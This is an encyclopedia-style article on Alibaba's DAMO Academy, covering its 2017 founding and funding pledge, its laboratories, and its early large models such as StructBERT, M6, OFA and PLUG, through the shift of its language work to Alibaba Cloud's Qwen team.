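# Alibaba DAMO Academy: Alibaba's research institute and its early large models

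## Founding, funding pledge and first laboratories, 2017–2020

DAMO Academy (达摩院, DAMO for short) is the research institute of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba launched it in Hangzhou on 11 October 2017 to pursue basic science and long-range technology in fields including quantum computing, chips and machine learning. The institute matters to the history of Chinese AI mainly for its early large models. Its researchers presented M6, a family of models for text and images, in 2021, and Alibaba Cloud built its 2023 chatbot Tongyi Qianwen on DAMO's language models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba donates its quantum lab to local university*.

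Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each layer how strongly every token bears on the others. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, engineers train the network on a large general collection of text or images, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as filling in a missing word. Each wrong answer leads to a slight adjustment of the parameters. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training, then adapts the model to a particular job. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, here text and images. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it.

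### The launch

Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder and executive chairman, said at the company's annual Computing Conference that he had approved the institute only two weeks earlier. For years he had resisted calls to copy the research labs of IBM and Microsoft because he thought such a lab needed a rich parent company, according to Alizila (2017), Alibaba's own news site. In March 2017 Ma had already started a wider programme, called "NASA", to build an independent research department for the next twenty years. 何 (2017), a reporter for the Shanghai news site Kankanews, described DAMO as the organisation that would carry out the programme.

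Ma set the institute three aims: to outlive Alibaba, to serve two billion people, and to solve the problems of the future with technology. He wanted Alibaba, then 18 years old, to last at least 102 years, so DAMO would need to run for at least 85. He also wanted DAMO to support itself financially, though accounts differ on how firmly he put this. Guo (2017) wrote in *Solving problems of the future* that Ma required DAMO to be profitable once it had used its initial funding, while Alizila reported an expectation that it would eventually support itself. Either condition was hard to meet for an institute whose published list of research fields began with quantum computing.

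Jeff Zhang (Zhang Jianfeng), the group's chief technology officer, became DAMO's first head. The launch announcement, Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Launches Global Research Program for Cutting-edge Technology Development* (2017), listed seven planned labs in Beijing and Hangzhou in China, San Mateo and Bellevue in the United States, and Moscow, Tel Aviv and Singapore. Alibaba, which already employed about 25,000 engineers and scientists, wanted to recruit 100 researchers for the labs.

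Ten academics joined a board that was to advise on research directions. Six held posts at American institutions: Michael I. Jordan (Berkeley), George Church (Harvard and MIT), Avi Wigderson (Institute for Advanced Study), Jeannette Wing (Columbia), Kai Li (Princeton) and Henry Levy (University of Washington). The other four came from Chinese universities: Wen Gao and Ru Huang of Peking University, Hong Mei of the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Zhaohui Wu, president of Zhejiang University.

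In English, Alibaba explains the name as an acronym for "Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook". The Chinese name came from the novels of Jin Yong, in which, Zhang said at the launch, the Damo Academy is the highest school of martial arts. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Chinese lab that plans to rewire the world with AI* (2018) traced it to Dharma, the legendary Indian monk who is said to have brought Buddhism to China. The two explanations are compatible, because the academy in the novels is named after the monk.

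It remained unclear how separate DAMO would be from the rest of Alibaba. Ma presented it as independent of the company, and 何 wrote of "relative" independence from the group's existing research system. Zhang, however, told an interviewer that he hoped DAMO would not become a separate research institution and that he wanted a deeper connection with the core business (Sun, 2017, *Alibaba Aims to “Master the Laws” of AI*). DAMO would also absorb existing research teams at Alibaba and at its finance and logistics affiliates, Ant Financial and Cainiao, according to a Tech in Asia report quoted in Adafruit Daily's *Alibaba to invest 15b in tech* (2017). This unclear boundary makes it difficult to tell how much money DAMO had, and sometimes whether a result was DAMO's.

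### The RMB 100 billion pledge

The RMB 100 billion (about US$15 billion) most often associated with DAMO was Alibaba's planned research spending as a whole. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Group linked the money to DAMO's founding, but wrote that "the company expects to invest" more than US$15 billion in research over three years. Alizila also reported that Alibaba would invest the sum in research and development, including the creation of DAMO.

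Many other reports said the whole amount was for the institute. Guo attributed that version to Ma, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba to splash USD15 billion on its newly founded global research institute* (2017) attributed it to Zhang, so the executives may have spoken imprecisely on the day. The confusion also arose inside Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Jack Ma Lays Out Hopes, Vision For Alibaba Damo Academy* (2017) repeats the Alizila article almost word for word but assigns the US$15 billion to "the Alibaba DAMO Academy's research and development". A year later, the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2018) still reported that the money was mainly for hiring and paying researchers and for building and running labs.

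It is hard to believe that DAMO had a budget of RMB 100 billion over three years. Huanqiu put its research staff at up to 600 in September 2018, so such a budget would have come to about RMB 55 million, or US$8 million, per researcher per year.

Alibaba's accounts can be used to check the pledge if it is read as a promise about the whole group. The closest item is product development expenses, which are mainly pay for research and development staff, plus other costs directly tied to new technologies and products. The figures below, in millions of RMB, come from Alibaba Group's *Voluntary Announcement*, which updates its fiscal 2020 annual report, and from its fiscal 2021 annual report. Fiscal years end on 31 March.

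| Fiscal year | Product development expenses | Of which share-based pay | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22,754 | 7,374 | 15,380 |
| 2019 | 37,435 | 15,378 | 22,057 |
| 2020 | 43,080 | 13,654 | 29,426 |
| 2021 | 57,236 | 21,474 | 35,762 |

The three years of the pledge ran roughly from October 2017 to September 2020. Leaving out the first half of fiscal 2018 (RMB 9.8 billion) and adding the first half of fiscal 2021 (RMB 30.3 billion, as reported by Alibaba Group) gives about RMB 123.8 billion. By this measure, Alibaba comfortably exceeded its target.

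However, the margin depends on counting share awards. Without them, the total for the same three years is less than RMB 95 billion, even if awards in the half-years at either end are not deducted. Part of the share-based cost also had little to do with research, because Ant raised money at a higher valuation in fiscal 2019 and Alibaba had to book the increased value of the Ant awards its employees held. Alibaba records the depreciation of its servers elsewhere, though, and a broad definition of research investment might include some of it. The launch announcement contains no definition, so whether Alibaba kept its pledge depends on which expenses are counted.

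Not all of the pledged money was new. Alibaba's product development expenses rose 24% to US$2.48 billion in fiscal 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba to spend more than US$15bn on technology research* (2017). At that growth rate, Alibaba would have spent about US$11.6 billion over the following three fiscal years anyway, so about US$3.4 billion of the pledge was an increase over the existing trend. MIT Technology Review had expected DAMO to triple Alibaba's research budget to more than US$7 billion. The whole group's product development expenses were US$6.1 billion in fiscal 2020 and did not pass US$7 billion until fiscal 2021, when they reached US$8.7 billion.

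These figures don't give a budget for DAMO, because the income statements report a single product development expense for the whole group, which also covers routine engineering on shopping sites, databases and apps. Headcount allows a rough estimate. Six hundred researchers were about 2.4% of the 25,000 engineers and scientists Alibaba had in 2017, and the same share of the fiscal 2019 expense is RMB 0.9 billion. Senior scientists and quantum hardware cost more than the average engineer, so the true figure could be several times higher and still be a small part of the total.

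### The laboratories

By September 2018 Zhang had arranged the institute in what Alibaba called a "4+X" structure. China Banking News listed five research areas from DAMO's new website, which fit this structure: artificial intelligence, data, robotics, fintech and an "X Lab". These areas contained individual labs, including one for blockchain and one for quantum computing. Huanqiu listed research sites in Shenzhen and most of the cities in the original plan, but not Moscow. It also reported more than 200 joint projects with 99 universities. Staff numbers published that month range from "over 300" in Alibaba Cloud Developer's *Inside Alibaba Damo Academy’s 2018 Vision* to 500 to 600 researchers in Huanqiu's article.

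Nearly twenty well-known scientists from overseas joined Alibaba in the first half of 2018, including language specialists from Facebook and IBM. Other leading figures had worked there for years. Jin Rong, who ran the machine intelligence lab, had a job interview in 2014 that lasted less than five minutes and consisted of one question, about the biggest problem in combining business and technology. He later gave "application, application and application" as his three reasons for leaving his career abroad.

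Zhang also had a more theoretical ambition. He told Sun that the most important issue in AI was the lack of a solid theory of deep learning, and compared this with aircraft, which people built after they understood aerodynamics. DAMO's best-known early results were closer to Jin's answer than to Zhang's.

### Early results

Quantum computing was the main exception. DAMO took over a lab that Alibaba had set up in Shanghai with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015. Shi Yaoyun headed the work at DAMO, and Mario Szegedy, a two-time winner of the Gödel Prize in theoretical computer science, joined the group in 2018. Alibaba later donated the lab.

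The institute moved quickly towards chip products. At the September 2018 conference, Zhang announced a semiconductor company, Pingtouge, known in English as T-Head. Alibaba then released the Hanguang 800, a processor meant to run AI models for search, recommendation and customer service on its shopping sites, according to Digital News Asia's *Alibaba Damo Academy*.

In February 2020, DAMO researchers presented the institute's first widely reported medical system, software that detected COVID-19 from chest CT scans. It could read a scan in 20 seconds with 96% accuracy after training on data from more than 5,000 confirmed cases, according to Alizila's *How DAMO Academy’s AI System Detects Coronavirus Cases*. A hospital in Zhengzhou began using it on 16 February. KrASIA's *Alibaba says its AI-powered algorithm can identify coronavirus infections with 96% accuracy* explained that the figure measured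 how well the software distinguished COVID-19 from ordinary viral pneumonia. It does not give an error rate for people with healthy lungs or other diseases.

Language research led most directly to the large models. In early 2018 an Alibaba team took first place on SQuAD, a Stanford test in which a program answers questions about short passages of English text. The company had first entered in September 2017, and its program now scored above the human average. MIT Technology Review cautioned that this did not mean the program understood what it read. Si Luo, a member of the team and DAMO's chief scientist for natural language, said that Alibaba already used the program in automated customer support.

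In August 2019 Si and seven colleagues published a pretrained language model of their own. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, started from BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. Google's pretraining hides 15% of the tokens in a text and has the model predict them. The Alibaba researchers kept that task and added another, in which they shuffled some runs of three consecutive tokens and trained the model to restore the order. Formally, for a shuffled run of length *K*, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

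$$\sum \log P(\mathrm{pos}_1=t_1,\ldots,\mathrm{pos}_K=t_K \mid t_1,\ldots,t_K,\theta),$$

the probability of putting every token back in its place. Longer runs would teach the model to rebuild longer stretches but would also feed it more scrambled text, and the researchers settled on *K* = 3 as a compromise.

StructBERT's developers also replaced BERT's sentence-pair training task, which they considered too easy because BERT gets it right 97–98% of the time. BERT has to decide whether one sentence follows another, while StructBERT has to decide whether the second sentence comes after the first, before it, or from a different document.

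On GLUE, a set of nine English language tests, the large StructBERT averaged 83.9, compared with 80.5 for the large BERT. When the researchers removed one new task at a time from the smaller model, the effect varied by skill. Without the word-order task, accuracy at judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 85.8% to 81.7%, close to BERT's 80.9%. Neither task made much difference to sentiment classification. StructBERT's top score of 89.0 was the best among published models at the time, but it is weaker evidence for the method because it came from an ensemble, which combined the answers of several models and was built on RoBERTa, Facebook's improved BERT. A RoBERTa ensemble without the new tasks had already scored 88.5.

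The paper lists its authors' affiliation as Alibaba Group, so it is linked to DAMO only through Si's position there. The large version of the model had 340 million parameters and took about a week to train on 64 graphics processors. The first M6 model, two years later, had roughly thirty times as many parameters.

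## M6 and the other early large models, 2020–2022

M6 stands for MultiModality-to-MultiModality Multitask Mega-transformer. Its developers presented versions with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters in March 2021, one with 1 trillion in May and one with 10 trillion in October.

Multimodal models of the time were trained almost entirely on English data. In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) therefore began by building a Chinese dataset. After some content filtering, it contained 292 GB of text and 60.5 million images (1.9 TB) from encyclopedias, forums, question-and-answer sites, web pages and product listings. About three-quarters of the images came from ordinary web pages, and the researchers used the text surrounding these images as their descriptions. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model released in 2020, on 570 GB of text.

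### How M6 worked

Most earlier multimodal models ran an object detector over each picture and gave the transformer a list of detected objects. M6's developers dropped this step because product photos contain few objects. In a sample of one million, over 90% showed fewer than five. The developers instead cut each image into a grid of patches and used ResNet-50, an existing image-recognition network, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. The sequence of patches then has the same form as a sequence of tokens, so one transformer can process both.

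Many systems that turn one text into another use an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. In the encoder, every token can draw on every other token, while the decoder can draw only on what it has already written. M6 does both jobs in one network by using different masks, which are rules about which positions can draw on which. Its input consists of the image patches, a damaged copy of the text, and the complete text. The patches and damaged text can draw on positions in both directions, but within the complete text, each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

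By leaving segments empty, the researchers could train the same network on four tasks:

- language modelling, in which M6 predicts each next token from the text so far;
- text denoising, in which it restores a damaged text;
- image captioning, in which it writes a description from the patches alone;
- image-based text denoising, in which it restores a damaged text with the help of the image.

The removed words make up 15% of the text. A single marker replaces each run of removed words, so M6 must also predict the run's length.

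M6 could also generate images after fine-tuning. A separate network translated each training picture into a sequence of discrete codes, like words from a fixed vocabulary. M6 learned to produce the matching codes from a text, and a generator turned the codes back into a picture. The team fine-tuned this version on 1.8 million product images and titles from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. It could draw camouflage high heels, a product the researchers believed did not exist. They published sample pictures but no score for image quality.

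### Results of the first models

M6 clearly beat its baselines, but these were not very demanding. On questions about images, a transformer the team built for comparison answered 66.8% correctly, M6-base (327 million parameters) 71.0% and M6-10B 74.7%. The test had only 200 questions, so M6-10B's lead over M6-base amounts to about seven answers. In captioning, human judges scored the correctness of product descriptions from 0 to 5, and the averages were 2.58 for another transformer baseline, 3.05 for M6-base and 3.50 for M6-10B. M6-base also matched product images to search phrases with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for InterBERT, an earlier model by several of the same researchers.

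The conference version of the paper, which Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) presented in August, compares M6-10B with CPM, another group's Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Without any fine-tuning, M6-10B classified news headlines better than CPM (72.7% against 70.3%) and did about as well in reading comprehension. It did worse at choosing the right idiom for a sentence (65.3% against 68.5%). The researchers lacked the hardware to train M6-10B on more than about 30 million samples, and they suspected that this had limited its performance.

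### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

M6-10B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, so computation grows in step with size. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2020) described Alibaba's software for training large models in *Whale*, a paper they later extended to cover M6. They estimated that a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need at least 256,000 of Nvidia's V100 graphics processors (GPUs).

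For M6-100B the team turned to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which Google had already used for very large models. Each transformer layer normally contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE layer replaces it with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, give the calculation for a token *x* as

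$$\tilde{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_iE_i(x),\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(g),\qquad g=\mathrm{topk}(\mathrm{softmax}(W_gx)).$$

Here $W_g$ holds the router's parameters, $E_i$ is an expert, *k* is the number of experts per token, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are four experts with router scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The router keeps the top two scores, and a second softmax turns them into weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The layer runs only those two experts for this token, and its output is 0.55 times the first expert's result plus 0.45 times the second's.

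The experts sit on different GPUs, so a popular expert could hold up all the others. Each one therefore has a fixed capacity,

$$C=\frac{kT}{N}\times\gamma,$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in a batch, *N* the number of experts and γ a safety margin, which was usually 1.25 for M6-T. With 16 tokens, four experts and *k* = 1, an even split would give each expert four tokens, and the margin raises the limit to five. If the router sends seven tokens to one expert, two of them skip it and pass unchanged to the next layer. An expert that receives only three tokens fills its two spare places with blanks, which still cost computing time.

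To compare M6-10B and M6-100B, the team used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

M6-10B reached a negative log perplexity of −2.253 and M6-100B reached −2.297, which correspond to perplexities of about 9.5 and 9.9. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the smaller model did slightly better, but it took twice as long to reach its result.

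M6-100B has ten times as many parameters as M6-10B, but the extra parameters did not help. It has the same depth and width as the small M6-base, with 1,024 experts in each MoE layer, so it does far less computation per token than M6-10B. The comparison was also uneven, as Lin and colleagues acknowledged, because M6-10B had already trained on plain text and began its multimodal training with about a third of the usual error.

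### M6-T: one trillion parameters

Google's developers had added a training penalty that pushed the router to use all experts equally. The M6-T paper tested whether this helps. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 500,000 steps, once with the penalty and once without it. The penalty evened out the loads, but log perplexity was worse with it (2.694 against 2.645), and so was perplexity on product captions (9.97 against 9.72). The differences are small and come from one small model, but they suggest that balance matters mainly for speed rather than quality. The team left the penalty out of M6-10T.

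The number of experts per token, *k*, mattered more. Raising it from one to two cut caption perplexity from 9.72 to 8.77, and raising it to four cut perplexity to 8.28. But standard routers pick experts one after another, which takes longer as *k* grows. Yang and colleagues therefore used a method they called expert prototyping, which divides the experts into *k* groups, each with its own router, and has every router pick one expert at the same time.

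The benefit of prototyping depended on model size. When the researchers limited expert capacity to keep computation constant, prototyping with two groups gave the small model a perplexity of 9.24, clearly worse than the 8.84 from ordinary two-expert routing. In a model with over 10 billion parameters, prototyping was slightly better, at 5.64 against 5.73, and about 5% faster per step.

The team then built a model with 1 trillion parameters on 480 V100s, whereas Google had used 2,048 of its own processor cores for comparable models. With prototyping, the model reached a given perplexity about five times as fast as an ordinary MoE model of the same size. To keep training stable, the researchers had to halve the default learning rate and shrink the initial weights tenfold. Limited computing power and hardware problems ended the run after 30,000 steps.

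### M6-10T: ten trillion parameters

Memory was the main obstacle for the next model, which had 10 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the parameters fill 20 TB, while 512 V100s with 32 GB each hold about 16 TB. Training also needs memory for gradients, which record how each parameter should change, and for the optimiser's running statistics.

In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) solved this partly by moving parameters to the servers' main memory. Each server had eight GPUs and about 750 GB of main memory, so 64 servers had about 48 TB. But the connection between main memory and the GPUs is slow. In a trial with a model of 78 billion parameters, a training step took 89 seconds when all 48 layers were in main memory and 45 seconds when half stayed on the GPUs.

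The researchers also found a way to postpone the problem, which they called "Pseudo-to-Real". It has two stages:

1. All layers share one set of weights. A 48-layer model then needs to store only about a forty-eighth of its layer parameters, although each token still passes through 48 layers of computation.
2. The researchers copy the shared weights into every layer and remove the link between them. At first the full model behaves exactly like the shared one. As training continues, the layers grow apart.

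They tested the method on an English model with 1.4 billion parameters. On 48 V100 GPUs, the shared version processed 248 samples a second, compared with 48 for the full version. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) and a score for headline-style summaries based on how many words they share with human-written ones (higher is better). The first three models trained for the same length of time.

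| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights throughout | 90 million | 56.79 | 36.8 |
| Separate weights throughout | 1.4 billion | 26.80 | 36.9 |
| Shared, then unlinked | 90 million, then 1.4 billion | 23.60 | 37.3 |
| Shared, then unlinked, longer training | 90 million, then 1.4 billion | 16.52 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary smaller M6 | 350 million | 16.59 | 38.8 |

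The method gave the best results in a fixed amount of time. In the last two rows, a model four times as big barely improved on the small one in perplexity and wrote worse summaries, which is less encouraging for the larger project. The researchers left how to fine-tune large models to future work.

M6-10T has 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts in 80 groups, so a token uses at most 80 experts per layer, less than 1% of the total. The first, shared stage of training ran on 256 GPUs at 14 seconds a step. The full model needed all 512 GPUs and took about 180 seconds a step. The team completed 15,000 steps in around ten days. If those step times held throughout, the shared stage took under two days but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the steps.

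Whale, the training software, distributed the experts over the GPUs. Users mark which parts of a model to copy to every GPU and which to split, and Whale works out the remaining details. Adding the experts to M6 took four extra lines of code. Whale can also give faster GPUs a larger share of the work, which made training 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a mixture of V100s and older P100s. Alibaba released Whale as open source.

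### "World's largest" at "1% of the energy"

DAMO announced M6-10T on 8 November 2021 as the world's largest pretrained AI model, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World's Largest AI Pre-Training Model*. This appears to have been true by parameter count. The previous record-holder, Wu Dao 2.0 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 1.75 trillion parameters. Du (2021) had reported it as the "world's largest" that June.

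But an MoE model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its ability. Lin and colleagues showed that M6-10T's perplexity fell faster per training sample than that of the 1-trillion-parameter model, but left open whether this would lead to better results on tasks. Neither their paper nor the announcement gives a task score for M6-10T or a way to download it. Lin and colleagues promised only a cautious release with limited access.

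Sources give two incompatible versions of the claim about M6's energy use relative to GPT-3. In Alizila's 2022 interview *Why We Need Green Artificial Intelligence, Alibaba's DAMO Academy Explains*, DAMO scientist Yang Hongxia said M6 was 50 times the size of GPT-3 and used 1% of the energy. Pandaily and Huanqiu's *达摩院公布多模态大模型M6最新进展 参数已达到10万亿* (2021) reported that M6 used 1% of GPT-3's energy at the same number of parameters.

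Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the average power per V100, including its share of the server, at 325 watts. At that power, M6-10T's 512 GPUs would have used about 40 MWh over their ten days of training, or about 123,000 GPU-hours. Cooling and other overheads would raise this to 44 MWh in an efficient data centre and 63 MWh in an average American one.

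M6-10T therefore used roughly 3–5% of GPT-3's energy. The share may be a little lower, since the first stage needed only half the GPUs and a GPU draws less power while it waits for data. But the average power would have to be less than a third of the measured value for the share to fall to 1%, so Yang's figure is probably too low by a factor of three or more.

The claim about energy use holds easily for models of equal size. Jia and colleagues could train a mixture-of-experts (MoE) version of M6 with 100 billion parameters on 100 million samples in 1.5 days with 128 V100s, using about 1.5 MWh. Scaled up to GPT-3's size, that is still only about 0.2% of the energy used to train GPT-3. But GPT-3 is a dense model, while the MoE version of M6 uses only a small share of its parameters for any given input.

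Much of the saving also came from training less. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on software that tracks the emissions of training, cites 3.14 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. A dense transformer needs about six operations per parameter and token, which implies about 300 billion tokens. M6-10T processed eight samples per GPU at each step, or at most 61 million in all. If they were as long as M6-100B's samples, at 272 tokens, the total is about 17 billion tokens, or 6% of GPT-3's. By this rough estimate, M6-10T used a little over half as much energy per token as GPT-3, and the short training run explains most of the difference in total energy. That is still an achievement for a model 57 times as large, but it was not unique to M6. Patterson and colleagues calculated that Google had trained an MoE translation model with 600 billion parameters on 24 MWh.

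DAMO also compared the energy used to train GPT-3 with a car journey to the moon and back. The paper *Carbontracker* likewise converts GPT-3's emissions into car travel, but assumes that the V100s ran at their full theoretical speed. On that assumption, GPT-3 would have taken only about 671,000 GPU-hours, and M6-10T's 123,000 would be 18% of that. If DAMO relied on this paper, its 1% claim is even harder to defend.

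### Why DAMO wanted efficiency, and what M6 was for

Yang told Alizila that the work on efficiency began with a shortage of hardware. Unlike Google and Facebook, most Chinese technology companies did not have plenty of processors. Yang estimated that 128 GPUs were enough for a model with 10 billion parameters, but that a trillion-parameter model would need 12,800 without new methods. The Whale developers had a similar problem inside Alibaba, where a request for hundreds of identical high-end GPUs usually meant a long wait.

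Alibaba used M6 mainly in its own businesses. On Taobao it matched searches to pictures, so a customer searching for a "rugged" mug could find one even if the seller had not used that word. It also sketched clothes for Alibaba's manufacturing arm and wrote scripts for a virtual presenter on Tmall, another Alibaba shopping site. By November 2021 M6 had more than 40 uses and handled over 100 million requests a day, according to Huanqiu, and outside customers could reach it through a service platform. These figures are probably for the smaller versions, since M6-10T was too large even for the memory of 512 GPUs.

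### PLUG, OFA and the question of authorship

DAMO developed a separate language model, PLUG, as part of its AliceMind collection. The November 2021 announcement also covered PLUG's growth to 2 trillion parameters and described the model as the largest Chinese language model in the world, but included no test results for it.

The next models in the M6 series were smaller. In *OFA* ("One For All"), Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) presented five models with 33 million to 930 million parameters. OFA treats every task as turning one sequence into another, following a written instruction. To locate an object, for example, it writes the corners of a box as four special tokens from the same vocabulary as its words and image codes.

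The largest OFA scored 82.0% on a standard English test of questions about images. Microsoft's Florence had reached 80.4% after training on 900 million image-text pairs, and Google's SimVLM 80.3% after training on 1.8 billion. OFA used 20 million, all from public datasets. This comparison somewhat exaggerates OFA's advantage, because its pretraining also included question answering and hand-labelled objects. OFA had less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters as M6-10T, but unlike M6-10T, it had open weights and results that outsiders could compare with those of other models.

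The OFA paper gives its authors' affiliation as DAMO Academy, but the M6-T and M6-10T papers and the first version of the M6 paper name only Alibaba Group, plus Tsinghua University for the M6 paper's outside co-authors. This is apparently because those three papers include engineers who built Whale among their authors. The conference version of the M6 paper moves most of these engineers to the acknowledgements and gives the remaining Alibaba authors' affiliation as DAMO. *Key Technologies and Applications of Extremely Large-Scale Multimodal Pre-Trained Model M6* (Lin, Zhou and Yang, 2022), an overview by three of the main authors, also credits DAMO with all four sizes of M6. M6 was therefore DAMO's project, built with help from engineers elsewhere in the group.

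## Reorganisation, the move to Qwen and the institute's present work, 2022–2026

DAMO was still developing Alibaba's large models in early 2022. By autumn 2023 they belonged to Alibaba Cloud, and DAMO now works mainly on medicine, chips and industrial planning.

### From DAMO to Alibaba Cloud

In September 2022 DAMO introduced Tongyi, a common brand for its large models that covered OFA and the AliceMind language models. Two months later Alibaba launched ModelScope, an online library of models that anyone can download. ModelScope grew from 1 million users in April 2023 to 16 million in June 2025, when it held more than 70,000 models, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). By then it was an Alibaba Cloud platform.

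Zhou Jingren came to Alibaba from Microsoft, led the creation of iDST, the research institute that preceded DAMO, and co-wrote the M6 papers. At the end of 2022 he became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud while also serving as deputy head of DAMO and head of Tongyi Lab, the unit behind the models, as 林 (2026) reported in *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？*. Jeff Zhang was still head of DAMO in January 2023, according to a Chinese-language company release, 阿里巴巴 (2023), which put generative AI first in the institute's annual list of technology trends.

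Alibaba Cloud presented Tongyi Qianwen, its chatbot based on DAMO's language models, in April 2023. Caixin reported in *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) that the chatbot opened to the general public on 13 September, after the authorities approved its registration. By then the phone maker Oppo, Zhejiang University and Alibaba's Taobao and DingTalk were among those building applications on it or training their own models with Alibaba Cloud.

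Exactly when the language and vision researchers changed teams is unclear. The OFA paper listed DAMO as the researchers' affiliation in 2022. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), published in September 2023, was signed "Qwen Team, Alibaba Group". Zhou Jingren's promotion suggests that the move began around the end of 2022, but it may have been gradual. *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* (连线Insight, 2026), a commentary on his career, still gave his title as deputy head of DAMO in March 2026. According to the same article, the Qwen team was led first by Zhou Chang and then by Lin Junyang. Both had worked on M6.

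### The researchers behind M6 and Qwen

Qwen, short for Qianwen, became the name of the whole model family. Its first technical report has 48 authors. The first M6 paper has 25, 22 of whom worked at Alibaba, and ten of those 22 names also appear on the Qwen report. The ten include the M6 paper's first four authors (Lin Junyang, Men Rui, Yang An and Zhou Chang) and Zhou Jingren. Bai Jinze, who comes first in the Qwen report's alphabetical list, had worked on M6-10T. Some of these names are common in China, so a match does not always prove that two authors are the same person, but Zhou Chang's email address is the same in both papers.

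Those who did not move on to Qwen often specialised in other work. M6-10T lists 12 authors, five of whom are also on the Qwen report. Six of the other seven were engineers who built Whale, the training software. The seventh, Yang Hongxia, was the corresponding author on M6-10T and one of two corresponding authors on the first M6 paper.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) still lists all eleven researchers from the two M6 papers. The M6 group supplied Qwen's first leaders, but most of the team came from elsewhere, and the eleven made up less than a quarter of the first Qwen report's authors.

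### A different design

The models themselves have much less in common.

| | M6 (2021) | Qwen (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data | Text and images | Text; a separate model, Qwen-VL, also handles images |
| Pretraining tasks | Four, including restoring damaged text and captioning images | Predicting the next token |
| Vocabulary | WordPiece, the method BERT uses | An extended version of an OpenAI vocabulary |
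| Size | 327 million to 10 trillion parameters, with mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs from 100 billion | 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, all dense |
| Pretraining data | 112 billion tokens, mainly Chinese, and 60.5 million images | Up to 3 trillion tokens, largely English and Chinese, including code |
| Release | Limited access | Open weights for the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters |

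Qwen's developers adapted the design of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released in February 2023, rather than starting from M6. For example, they used LLaMA's method of recording word order, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that the distance between two tokens affects how strongly they bear on each other. They replaced LLaMA's vocabulary, which suited Chinese poorly, with OpenAI's and added common Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 entries. They also used separate tables of numbers to represent input and output tokens. M6 had used one table for both, which saves memory, but early experiments suggested that separate tables would give Qwen better results.

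The two teams also used their computing power in opposite ways. M6's developers had used scarce hardware to train as many parameters as possible, and two years later some of the same people trained a far smaller model on far more tokens. M6-10T had about 700 times as many parameters as Qwen-14B, the largest of these Qwen models, but by the rough estimate given earlier it trained on about 17 billion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for Qwen-14B. At six operations per parameter per token, training Qwen-14B took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 80% of the figure for GPT-3.

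This approach produced a competitive model. On MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, Qwen-14B scored 66.3%, compared with 69.8% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On school mathematics problems, they scored 61.3% and 63.3% respectively. Qwen-14B led by 72.1% to 50.1% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam test, though Meta had trained Llama 2 mostly on English. Qwen-14B still trailed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

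Qwen's pretraining data included tasks with worked answers, which can raise test scores. Bai and colleagues removed any of these tasks that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test they reported, a filter that catches copied questions but not reworded ones.

The developers trained Qwen-Chat, the conversational version, in two further stages that the M6 papers do not include. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer and used its scores to adjust the chat model.

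In 2024 Alibaba returned to MoE designs with Qwen2, which included one MoE model alongside dense models of up to 72 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that Qwen2 drew on M6, since Google had used the technique before either of them.

Qwen's release policy resembles OFA's more than that of the large M6 models. Alibaba made Qwen-7B free for most users but required organisations with more than 100 million monthly users to get a licence, according to *China's LLMs Open Up*. 连线Insight credits Zhou Jingren with pushing for open release when much of the industry was keeping its models closed. By September 2025 Alibaba had released more than 300 Tongyi models, which users had downloaded over 600 million times. But in November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

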